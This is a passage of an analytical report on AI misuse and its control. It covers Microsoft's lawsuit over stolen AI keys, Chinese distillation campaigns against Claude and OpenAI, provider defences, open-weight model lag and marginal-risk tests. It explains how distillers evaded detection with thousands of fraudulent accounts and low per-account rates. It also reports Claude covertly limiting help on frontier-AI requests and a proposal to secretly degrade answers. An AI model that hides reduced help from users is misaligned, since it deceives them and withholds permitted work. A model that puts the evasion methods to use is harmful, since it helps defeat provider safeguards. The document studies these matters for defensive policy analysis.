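A default judgment is weak evidence that a legal theory is sound, because nobody has argued against the theory. Courts in cases like these may never consider, for example, the doubts about stolen passwords and digital locks.

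Defendants who appear in court have to hand over evidence. Google accused two men of running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They persuaded a New York judge to set aside a default by arguing that Google had not properly notified them and that the court had no power over them. Google eventually won by default anyway because the men failed to cooperate in producing evidence, as SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* explains.

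### What the court ordered

The Virginia court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation and redirect its traffic to Microsoft's investigators. The court also allowed expedited discovery, so Microsoft could demand records from other companies before any defendant had answered the complaint, and ordered that evidence be preserved where the group's systems were hosted. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, expected the site to yield evidence about who the operators were and how they made money.

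Microsoft had already stopped the original thefts by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys, apparently by September 2024, three months before it sued. It sought the seizure to prevent the group from returning with new keys, a reasonable aim given how quickly other keys had turned up after the first cancellation.

No final result has emerged. Microsoft's list of its operations, which runs to June 2026, mentions the court order and the seized domains in this case but no judgment, payment or arrest. The list reports arrests and prison sentences that followed other suits, so there was probably no arrest in this one by then. A default judgment is possible, since Microsoft does not announce all of them.

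### What such suits achieve

The suit was most successful at identifying people. When Microsoft sued, it knew the defendants only by their websites, software and stolen keys. Ten weeks later it had named four and traced several others to particular countries. Some of the information came from the group itself, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. After the case became public, members speculated about who the unidentified defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details online, a risk that a smaller company might not want its staff to face.

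Knowing suspects' names helps police, who can arrest them, while a company can only sue. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It withheld the names of two suspects, one in Illinois and one in Florida, because of possible criminal investigations, and dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect so that a civil case would not interfere.

In November 2024 the same Virginia court unsealed an order in another suit, against Abanoub Nady, an Egyptian accused of selling phishing kits, and Microsoft and its partner seized 240 websites, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell and Moring Represents Microsoft LF Projects Seize Illicit Websites* (2024). In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced Nady and other members of the group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. Nigerian police made arrests in December 2025, three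 months after Microsoft seized 338 domains from another phishing service. Suspects abroad can therefore face arrest, but only if police in their own country take up the case.

That is unlikely for some of the four named defendants. The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran or Vietnam and suspended its treaty with Hong Kong in 2020. Vietnam could still prosecute its own residents, but Microsoft's earlier case involving Vietnam ended in a request for a default judgment (Microsoft's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*). Microsoft had sued three men over an operation that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and none of them appeared in court. Microsoft says that seizing the operation's infrastructure still reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

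Collecting money would be harder still. Even in the United Kingdom, the most favorable of the four places, courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was in the foreign country when the case began or took part in it. A British resident who ignores a Virginia lawsuit may therefore be safer than one who contests it. British law has also barred the enforcement of triple damages since 1980, so the most valuable part of the racketeering claim could not be enforced there. Microsoft could sue in England instead. *Microsoft's Cross-Border Security Offensive Dismantles Global Cybercrime Networks* (Okeke, 2026) reports that the company brought its first civil action outside the United States in January 2026.

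Microsoft also claims a powerful deterrent effect. Panic in the group's chat channels suggests its members were frightened, at least for a while. But nobody has published figures on whether thefts of AI keys fell afterwards, and attackers were still using stolen keys in 2026, as in the ShinyHunters case. Few providers could bring many suits like this one. Microsoft has a Digital Crimes Unit with nearly two decades of experience, while a small AI company that finds a stolen key will usually just cancel it.

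## Copying a hosted model by training on its answers

Anyone who collects enough answers from a hosted model can use them to train another model. The provider cannot take those answers back, whereas Microsoft could cancel the keys stolen in the Storm-2139 case. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that users might reconstruct a hosted model by querying it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several of China's largest AI developers of doing this on a huge scale.

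### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a set of questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. For each token of a teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to that token, given the question and the tokens before it. Training changes the student's weights to raise those probabilities, usually by reducing

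L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and p(yₜ) is the student's probability for token number t. If the student gives every token a probability of 0.1, L is about 2.3. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero, because the student would then write exactly what the teacher wrote.

The student is trained without access to the teacher's weights and can be much smaller than the teacher. A developer that owns both models can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which contain more information than the single token the teacher outputs. An outsider usually has only the teacher's text to train on.

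AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* cites Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini and Gemma as examples. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for powerful chips, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. But it can transfer particular skills cheaply. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query.

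The most valuable material for training a copy is the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. A student model learns more from this than from the answer alone, so providers hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of having obtained hidden reasoning when DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. The article also suggests that fear of distillation may be why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning.

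A distilled model runs on its owner's computers, where the original provider's rate limits, terms, classifiers and bans do not apply. The distilled model could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples included refusals, but a developer that wants the original model's abilities has little reason to keep the refusals.

Anthropic also found that a student model can pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning skill carries over. It gave no figures. If it is right, a provider would have to do more than filter dangerous questions. It would also have to protect ordinary answers about programming and mathematics, which honest customers pay for.

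### The campaigns Anthropic described

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks, in which Claude scored answers so that another model could learn from the scores. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

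In its September report on misuse, Anthropic named seven companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

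Together these come to about 190 million. They cover periods of different lengths, so the totals are a poor guide to daily volume. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges average more than 860,000 a day, over three times Moonshot's rate.

Anthropic gives no totals for the remaining two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. A company that buys transcripts may never have had an account with the provider, in which case the provider has no account to ban and no contract to enforce against it.

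Some exchanges did not directly produce training data. Zhipu used most of its requests over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek relayed requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic's logs therefore held the data of people who thought they were using a Chinese service and had never accepted Anthropic's terms.

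The attributions rest mainly on evidence that only Anthropic holds. In February it said it had matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Alibaba denied wrongdoing when Anthropic first accused it in June. Anthropic had then counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September total implies more than 2 million a day for the rest of June and July. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace despite the public accusation, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

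### Why speed did not give the campaigns away

Even the largest campaign averaged a low request rate per account. The last row below comes from OpenAI's description of a campaign against its own models, and the other rows come from Anthropic.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | About 26 |
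| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | Up to 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |

In the February campaigns, each account averaged about 670 exchanges in all. At Alibaba's peak, each account sent about 0.6 requests a minute. In late November, Anthropic's lowest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests a minute for Opus 5.5. Alibaba used older Opus models, which may have had lower limits, but even a limit of 1,000 a minute would have been more than 1,600 times each account's rate.

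Spending caps were probably a bigger obstacle. An account that sends 860 requests a day makes about 26,000 a month, so a $500 monthly cap allows roughly two cents per request. Long answers from a strong model often cost more. This may be one reason the campaigns needed thousands of accounts, along with having to replace those Anthropic banned.

To halve Alibaba's peak traffic with a rate limit, Anthropic would have had to cap each account at about 430 requests a day. An honest programmer's AI agent can make that many requests within minutes.

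Anthropic instead found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. In its example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic identified DeepSeek's campaign from accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

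US security agencies recommended watching for similar signs in a joint advisory on 8 September. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several, including round-the-clock use without the breaks a person would take and new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost immediately. Some honest customers would also show these signs, such as a company that runs automated work overnight. Coordination between supposedly unrelated accounts is better evidence, since honest customers have little reason to coordinate.

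### The defences and their measured effect

In February Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. These routes were meant to widen access, but honest students and small companies now face more checks. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from any account that shows signs of resale or of use in an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

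On 12 October Anthropic announced that its newer defences had cut the amount distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. It was counting the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which had become 10 to 100 times fewer, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported. The defences have three parts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*:

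- Anthropic controls more tightly where Claude's hidden reasoning can go, so that one account cannot easily use reasoning produced for another.
- A classifier with two stages looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them.
- Persistent offenders face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

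Anthropic measured the fall in extraction only on its own platform, so the distillers may have moved to other providers rather than given up, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* pointed out. The figure also covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects. It counts reasoning tokens, so it doesn't measure the extraction of final answers, which distillers can still collect and train on.

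Even a 99% fall may leave enough exchanges to be useful. It would cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to roughly 1.5 million, while the Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples. Theirs was a small academic project, and copying a leading model's range of skills presumably takes far more. But Anthropic itself found that distillation can bring large gains from fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected.

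Better support comes from outside Anthropic. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Business Times carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The claim rests on a single anonymous source, but one with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

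Strong defences on a company's newest model can also send distillers to its older models or to another company's. Z.ai first tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they judged to be less protected. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre rated the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. How much of that skill came from distillation is unknown.

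Anthropic has lost revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic that its defences turned away, and the defences also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false alarms at under 0.1%. At that rate, a business that sends a million requests a month would have up to 1,000 blocked by mistake. It may also have to pay for some of them, because since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that it blocks before giving any answer. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers. Anthropic does not know how long its defences will hold against new methods, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

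In their September advisory, the US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers or route them to weaker models, without telling them. Distillers who knew they had been caught could change their approach, but if they don't know, they may train on poor data. However, an honest user flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way to find out or appeal.

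When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the model's technical documentation that Claude would recognise requests about developing leading AI models and limit its usefulness without telling the user. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry from researchers and promised to make these restrictions visible, though he would have preferred it to drop them.

### What OpenAI and the US agencies reported

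On 30 September, OpenAI described a smaller campaign. It began on 1 July and aimed to reveal the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026). OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July, after more than 15,000 users sent similar prompts. OpenAI found no breach of its systems or stored chats. It linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but could not establish that all of them worked together, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026).

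Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, about a week before the campaign peaked. The peak traffic therefore came too late to help train that release, though it could have helped train a later one.

Google has also published findings on hostile distillation. Its Gemini models appear alongside Claude, GPT and xAI's Grok in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and described DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of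 the data.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek had released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the period they gave is wrong.

The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 could be true, though the timing is tight. Because of the suspension in June, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 came out. That could have been enough, since developers often do the last stage of training on a comparatively small set of examples.

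### The Chinese replies and the charge of hypocrisy

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies use everywhere, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson said that American companies also distil Chinese models and that China shares its open models with them. The ministry also objected to the "broad geographical restrictions" in American companies' user agreements and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the issue a deliberate attack on China's progress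 in AI.

The comparison with American use of Chinese models is weak. A developer that releases a model's weights has usually invited others to build on it, so an American company can distil it without thousands of false identities. The complaint about geography is stronger, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, for national security reasons. Even a Chinese company willing to follow its rules could not become a customer. That might explain why a Chinese programmer uses a reseller, but it doesn't justify using stolen credit cards.

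Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. When US officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their counterparts defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to Khaleej Times. They made no concrete commitments. In recent months Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

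The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what went into the training data. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the companies they copy.

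Critics in the West have accused the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted that the companies complaining about distillation are themselves widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Authors could fairly ask why a company may train on their books without consent but forbid others to train on its answers.

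The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against the claim that training on someone else's output is itself theft. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody holds copyright in an AI model's answers. The charge has much less force against complaints about false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys, which would be wrong whatever the distillers did with the answers. It also doesn't affect the safety argument, because a capable model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not the original model's owner treated authors fairly.

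### Lawsuits and government action

None of the American companies appears to have sued a company it accuses of distillation. A ban on training rival models is the kind of term that Henderson and Lemley expected to fare worst in court. A lawsuit would also let the defendant demand evidence about the plaintiff's own training data, which the plaintiff might not want to reveal.

A suit based on how the accounts were opened would be more likely to succeed. Anthropic says that after it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Under the Power Ventures ruling, that could be computer fraud if Anthropic proved that Alibaba knew of the ban and controlled both groups. Unlike most of the people Microsoft sued, Alibaba is a large company with business in the United States, so a court could probably make it pay.

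The companies have relied on defences and on the government instead. Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* reports that they now share information about distillation attempts. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, promised in a 23 April memo to tell them what the government knew and to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable", as quoted in The Telegraph India's *White House accuses China of large-scale theft of US AI intellectual property*. In July his office accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions where covert distillation amounted to theft. Bessent also mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

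*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no company on the list for distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. Reuters noted in November that distillation itself is not illegal. Sanctions would avoid some of the difficulties of a lawsuit, because the government would not have to prove a breach of contract or a copyright in the answers. But officials would still need to decide how to distinguish a distillation campaign from a customer's heavy use of Claude, and Bessent's phrase "cross the line into IP theft" does not define that line.

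The government has acted more firmly on chips. Distillation takes computing power to process the answers and train the student model, so Anthropic argues that export controls limit copying as well as ordinary training. The November rule on American chips in foreign data centres could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027, according to The Business Times. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

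## Hosted access compared with openly released models

Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so any capabilities those models gain from distilling Claude can end up in copies that anyone can download and run, outside the control of Anthropic, Moonshot or Z.ai.

Some developers release model weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, while others allow almost any use. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 as restricted and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted. The table compares both kinds of release with hosted access.

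| Who can... | Hosted access | Weights with use restrictions | Unrestricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the speed or volume of use | The provider | Only the person running the model | Only the person running the model |
| Forbid a use | The provider and the law | The developer and the law | The law |
| Watch how people use the model | The provider | Only the person running it | Only the person running it |
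| Revoke access | The provider, within seconds | The developer on paper, but with no technical means | Nobody |
| Inspect the weights | The provider and anyone it invites | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Modify the model | The provider, and customers as far as it lets them | Anyone who downloads it, within the licence | Anyone who downloads it |

Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies, which can set limits, keep logs and close accounts like any other provider. But a banned customer can rent the same model from a competitor or download it.

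### Licences that cannot cut anyone off

Developers who want to restrict a downloadable model usually attach a behavioural-use licence. It lets people copy and change the model if they avoid certain uses and pass the same conditions on with every copy. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued for such licences because ethical guidelines are not binding and legislation is slow, while any developer can write a licence immediately.

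A license clause can put a principle into effect or guard against a known weakness. For example, IBM disclosed in a fact sheet that a weather model forecast badly outside the northeastern United States, so researchers wrote a clause that forbids using it anywhere else.

Their sample licence lets the developer respond to a breach by ending the licence, demanding that the user return or destroy every copy, announcing the violation on its website for a year, and disabling the software remotely. Remote disabling could work on an app that contacts its maker's server. But a weight file is only a list of numbers, so a hostile user can run it with a program that ignores any instruction to shut down.

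Contractor and colleagues knew that license terms would be harder to enforce if the developer didn't host the model. A developer that offers its model as an online service can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, but one that distributes copies has to threaten legal action. Because a lone developer may be unable to sue a large corporation, the group suggested that volunteers keep a public list of violations and recruit lawyers who would work for free. But violations are hard to notice when a language model runs on a private computer. A photographer can find a stolen picture on a website, whereas the developer of such a model, like the maker of a spelling corrector, can hardly tell who is using it without permission.

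Licences for openly released models restrain companies with legal departments, because their lawyers check the terms before staff build on outside software. A fraudster can ignore such a licence or a hosted provider's usage policy, but only the hosted provider can respond by closing the account.

Most developers choose licences without such restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found RAIL licences, the best-known family of behavioural-use licences, on 12.1% of models and open-source licences on 61.5%. Mistral, IBM, Alibaba and Microsoft had released prominent models with no restrictions on use. The wording of the clauses also varies between licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) drew on interviews with developers and data from more than 170,000 model repositories, and warned that this variety could confuse users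 and weaken the licences' effect. It recommended standard clauses, with room for special ones in fields such as medicine.

The legal basis for enforcement may also be weaker than Contractor and colleagues assumed. They expected developers to sue for breach of contract and for infringement of intellectual property. If Henderson and Lemley are right to doubt that copyright covers model weights, a developer may be able to sue only for breach of contract. The contract binds only people who accepted the licence, and someone who copied the file from a friend may not have done so.

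Some recent restrictions protect revenue more than the public. Moonshot set stricter conditions for Kimi K3 than for K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model while releasing a much smaller version under a permissive licence. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reported both restrictions in a summary of work by the research firm RedMonk.

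### How far behind open-weight models are

A provider's restrictions achieve little once people can download an open-weight model that does the same job, because a banned user can switch to it in an afternoon. Controlling access therefore works only for about as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models on 3 December. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on a general index of ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which no open-weight model had matched.

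The 93-day lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model has appeared. Raschka also noted that companies may reach a given score in private well before they release a model.

Other methods give longer lags. In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of four months. In *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers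 can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests may be a better guide to how useful a model is.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that these models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website. It also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

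GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the separate tasks. In the simulated attack it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute trusts the second result less because it comes from fewer networks, none of which had defenders. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Few people can run the strongest open-weight models themselves. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small-time criminal who wants an open-weight model only three months behind the leading model has to rent it from a cloud company, which could keep logs and close the account.

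According to an estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the lag could also grow to nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and defences against distillation have improved.

For the most dangerous capabilities, a lag of this length gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI describes it as a short window in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Defenders no longer have this window for phishing messages, because open-weight models have long been able to write them.

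### American companies and Chinese weights

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the chairmen of two US House committees, published the results of an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The models were cheap, customisable and almost as good as the best, and the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price companies wanted to pay.

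*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It also reports that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, and that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenRouter's records leave out companies that run the weights on their own machines, so they may understate the use of open-weight models. But its customers are mostly developers who shop around, so they may not represent American business generally.

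The chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. The chairmen argued that removing entrenched Chinese models would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

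Neither a government nor a developer can recall the copies. Analysts quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* doubted that a ban would work, since anyone can download the models and a ban might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. They thought the government could more easily discourage its own suppliers from using the models.

There is little evidence of actual harm. Uren thought the chairmen were vague about the risks to a company that uses a Chinese model, and noted that the delivery company DoorDash already treats the model's outputs as untrusted and checks the files before use. The investigation is better evidence that companies are choosing weights they can control over hosted models with higher prices and more restrictions. That choice weakens central access licensing whether or not the weights contain anything malicious.

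### Marginal risk

The lag shows how soon an open-weight model will catch up but not how much harm it will do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics judge harm by measuring a release's marginal risk, meaning the misuse it makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines.

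Their method has six steps:

1. Describe the threat: who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

To judge how much risk a downloadable model adds by explaining how to grow a dangerous bacterium, researchers need to check what the same person could learn from a library. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of threats including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and concluded that most had skipped steps like this one and that the evidence was too weak to settle how much risk open models added. In two worked examples, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake intimate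 images of real people.

The answer on software flaws may have changed since then. Firefox's programmers publish repairs to the browser's flaws before users receive the update, and anyone who reads a repair can work out how to attack browsers that still have the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks would need only one click from the victim.

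Skilled attackers could already do this, so the marginal risk comes from the lower cost and greater speed. Someone who asked a hosted model to do the same work would have to get past its filters and would leave a record. Mozilla could reduce the risk by delivering updates sooner after it publishes a repair, but software makers with slower updates would remain exposed. By the method's own standard, the marginal risk of releasing such a model is probably no longer low.

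One objection to the method is that the baseline keeps moving. Each new open-weight model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so every release passes. If each one raised the risk by 5%, the total would nearly double after 14 releases, though no single developer had appeared reckless. An assessor could avoid this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest rival.

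Hosted providers can also cite open models as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. They can argue that if a downloadable model will write a certain kind of malware, refusing to write it frustrates honest customers and barely slows criminals. But switching models usually takes some effort or money. Some attackers are unskilled, and some are using stolen keys and cannot afford to rent 64 chips.

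### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell worked out a more general test for restrictions, based on their Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios. The first compares the harm from all misuse with the benefit from all legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (M × h) / (U × v)

Here M is the number of misuses, h the average harm of each, U the number of legitimate uses and v the average value of each. The second ratio measures how well the restriction singles out misuse:

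Targetedness Ratio = (s × a) / (f × b)

Here s is the share of misuses that the restriction catches, f is the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, and a and b are the fractions of harm and value it removes from the cases it catches. Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition inverts the second ratio, but the equation fits their argument. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. Ignoring running costs, a restriction is worth having if the product is above 1.

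The filter in the earlier monitoring example caught 95% of 100 malicious conversations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of about 10 million harmless ones. If the provider blocks everything the filter flags, a and b are both 1, and the product is about 0.0095 × h/v. Blocking is therefore justified, even though 99% of the flags are wrong, if a malicious conversation does more than about 105 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. A conversation that helps someone rob a pensioner probably does that much harm, but one that produces a crude joke does not.

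Open-weight models lower a. If nine out of ten people the filter blocks get the same help from a downloaded model, a falls to 0.1, and the harm must be over 1,000 times the value. If honest users could switch just as easily, b would fall too and the threshold would stay the same, but they often can't. A hospital employee, for example, may use only software the hospital has approved, while a criminal can use anything.

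Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that act later, such as labelling fake content or prosecuting offenders, because a developer usually doesn't know the context of a request. They think restricting the capability itself makes sense when later measures would not work well enough, when the harm is very large, and when the restriction barely affects legitimate use.

In 2021 two researchers took a program designed to find new medicines and set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours, an ordinary laptop had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell propose that the owners of such programs offer them only through an API, block outputs above a certain toxicity, log every request and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for exceptions.

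That would not have stopped these two researchers, who had built their program from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people able to cause harm is still worthwhile. They give more weight to checks outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen orders. Those checks also work against someone who has downloaded a model.

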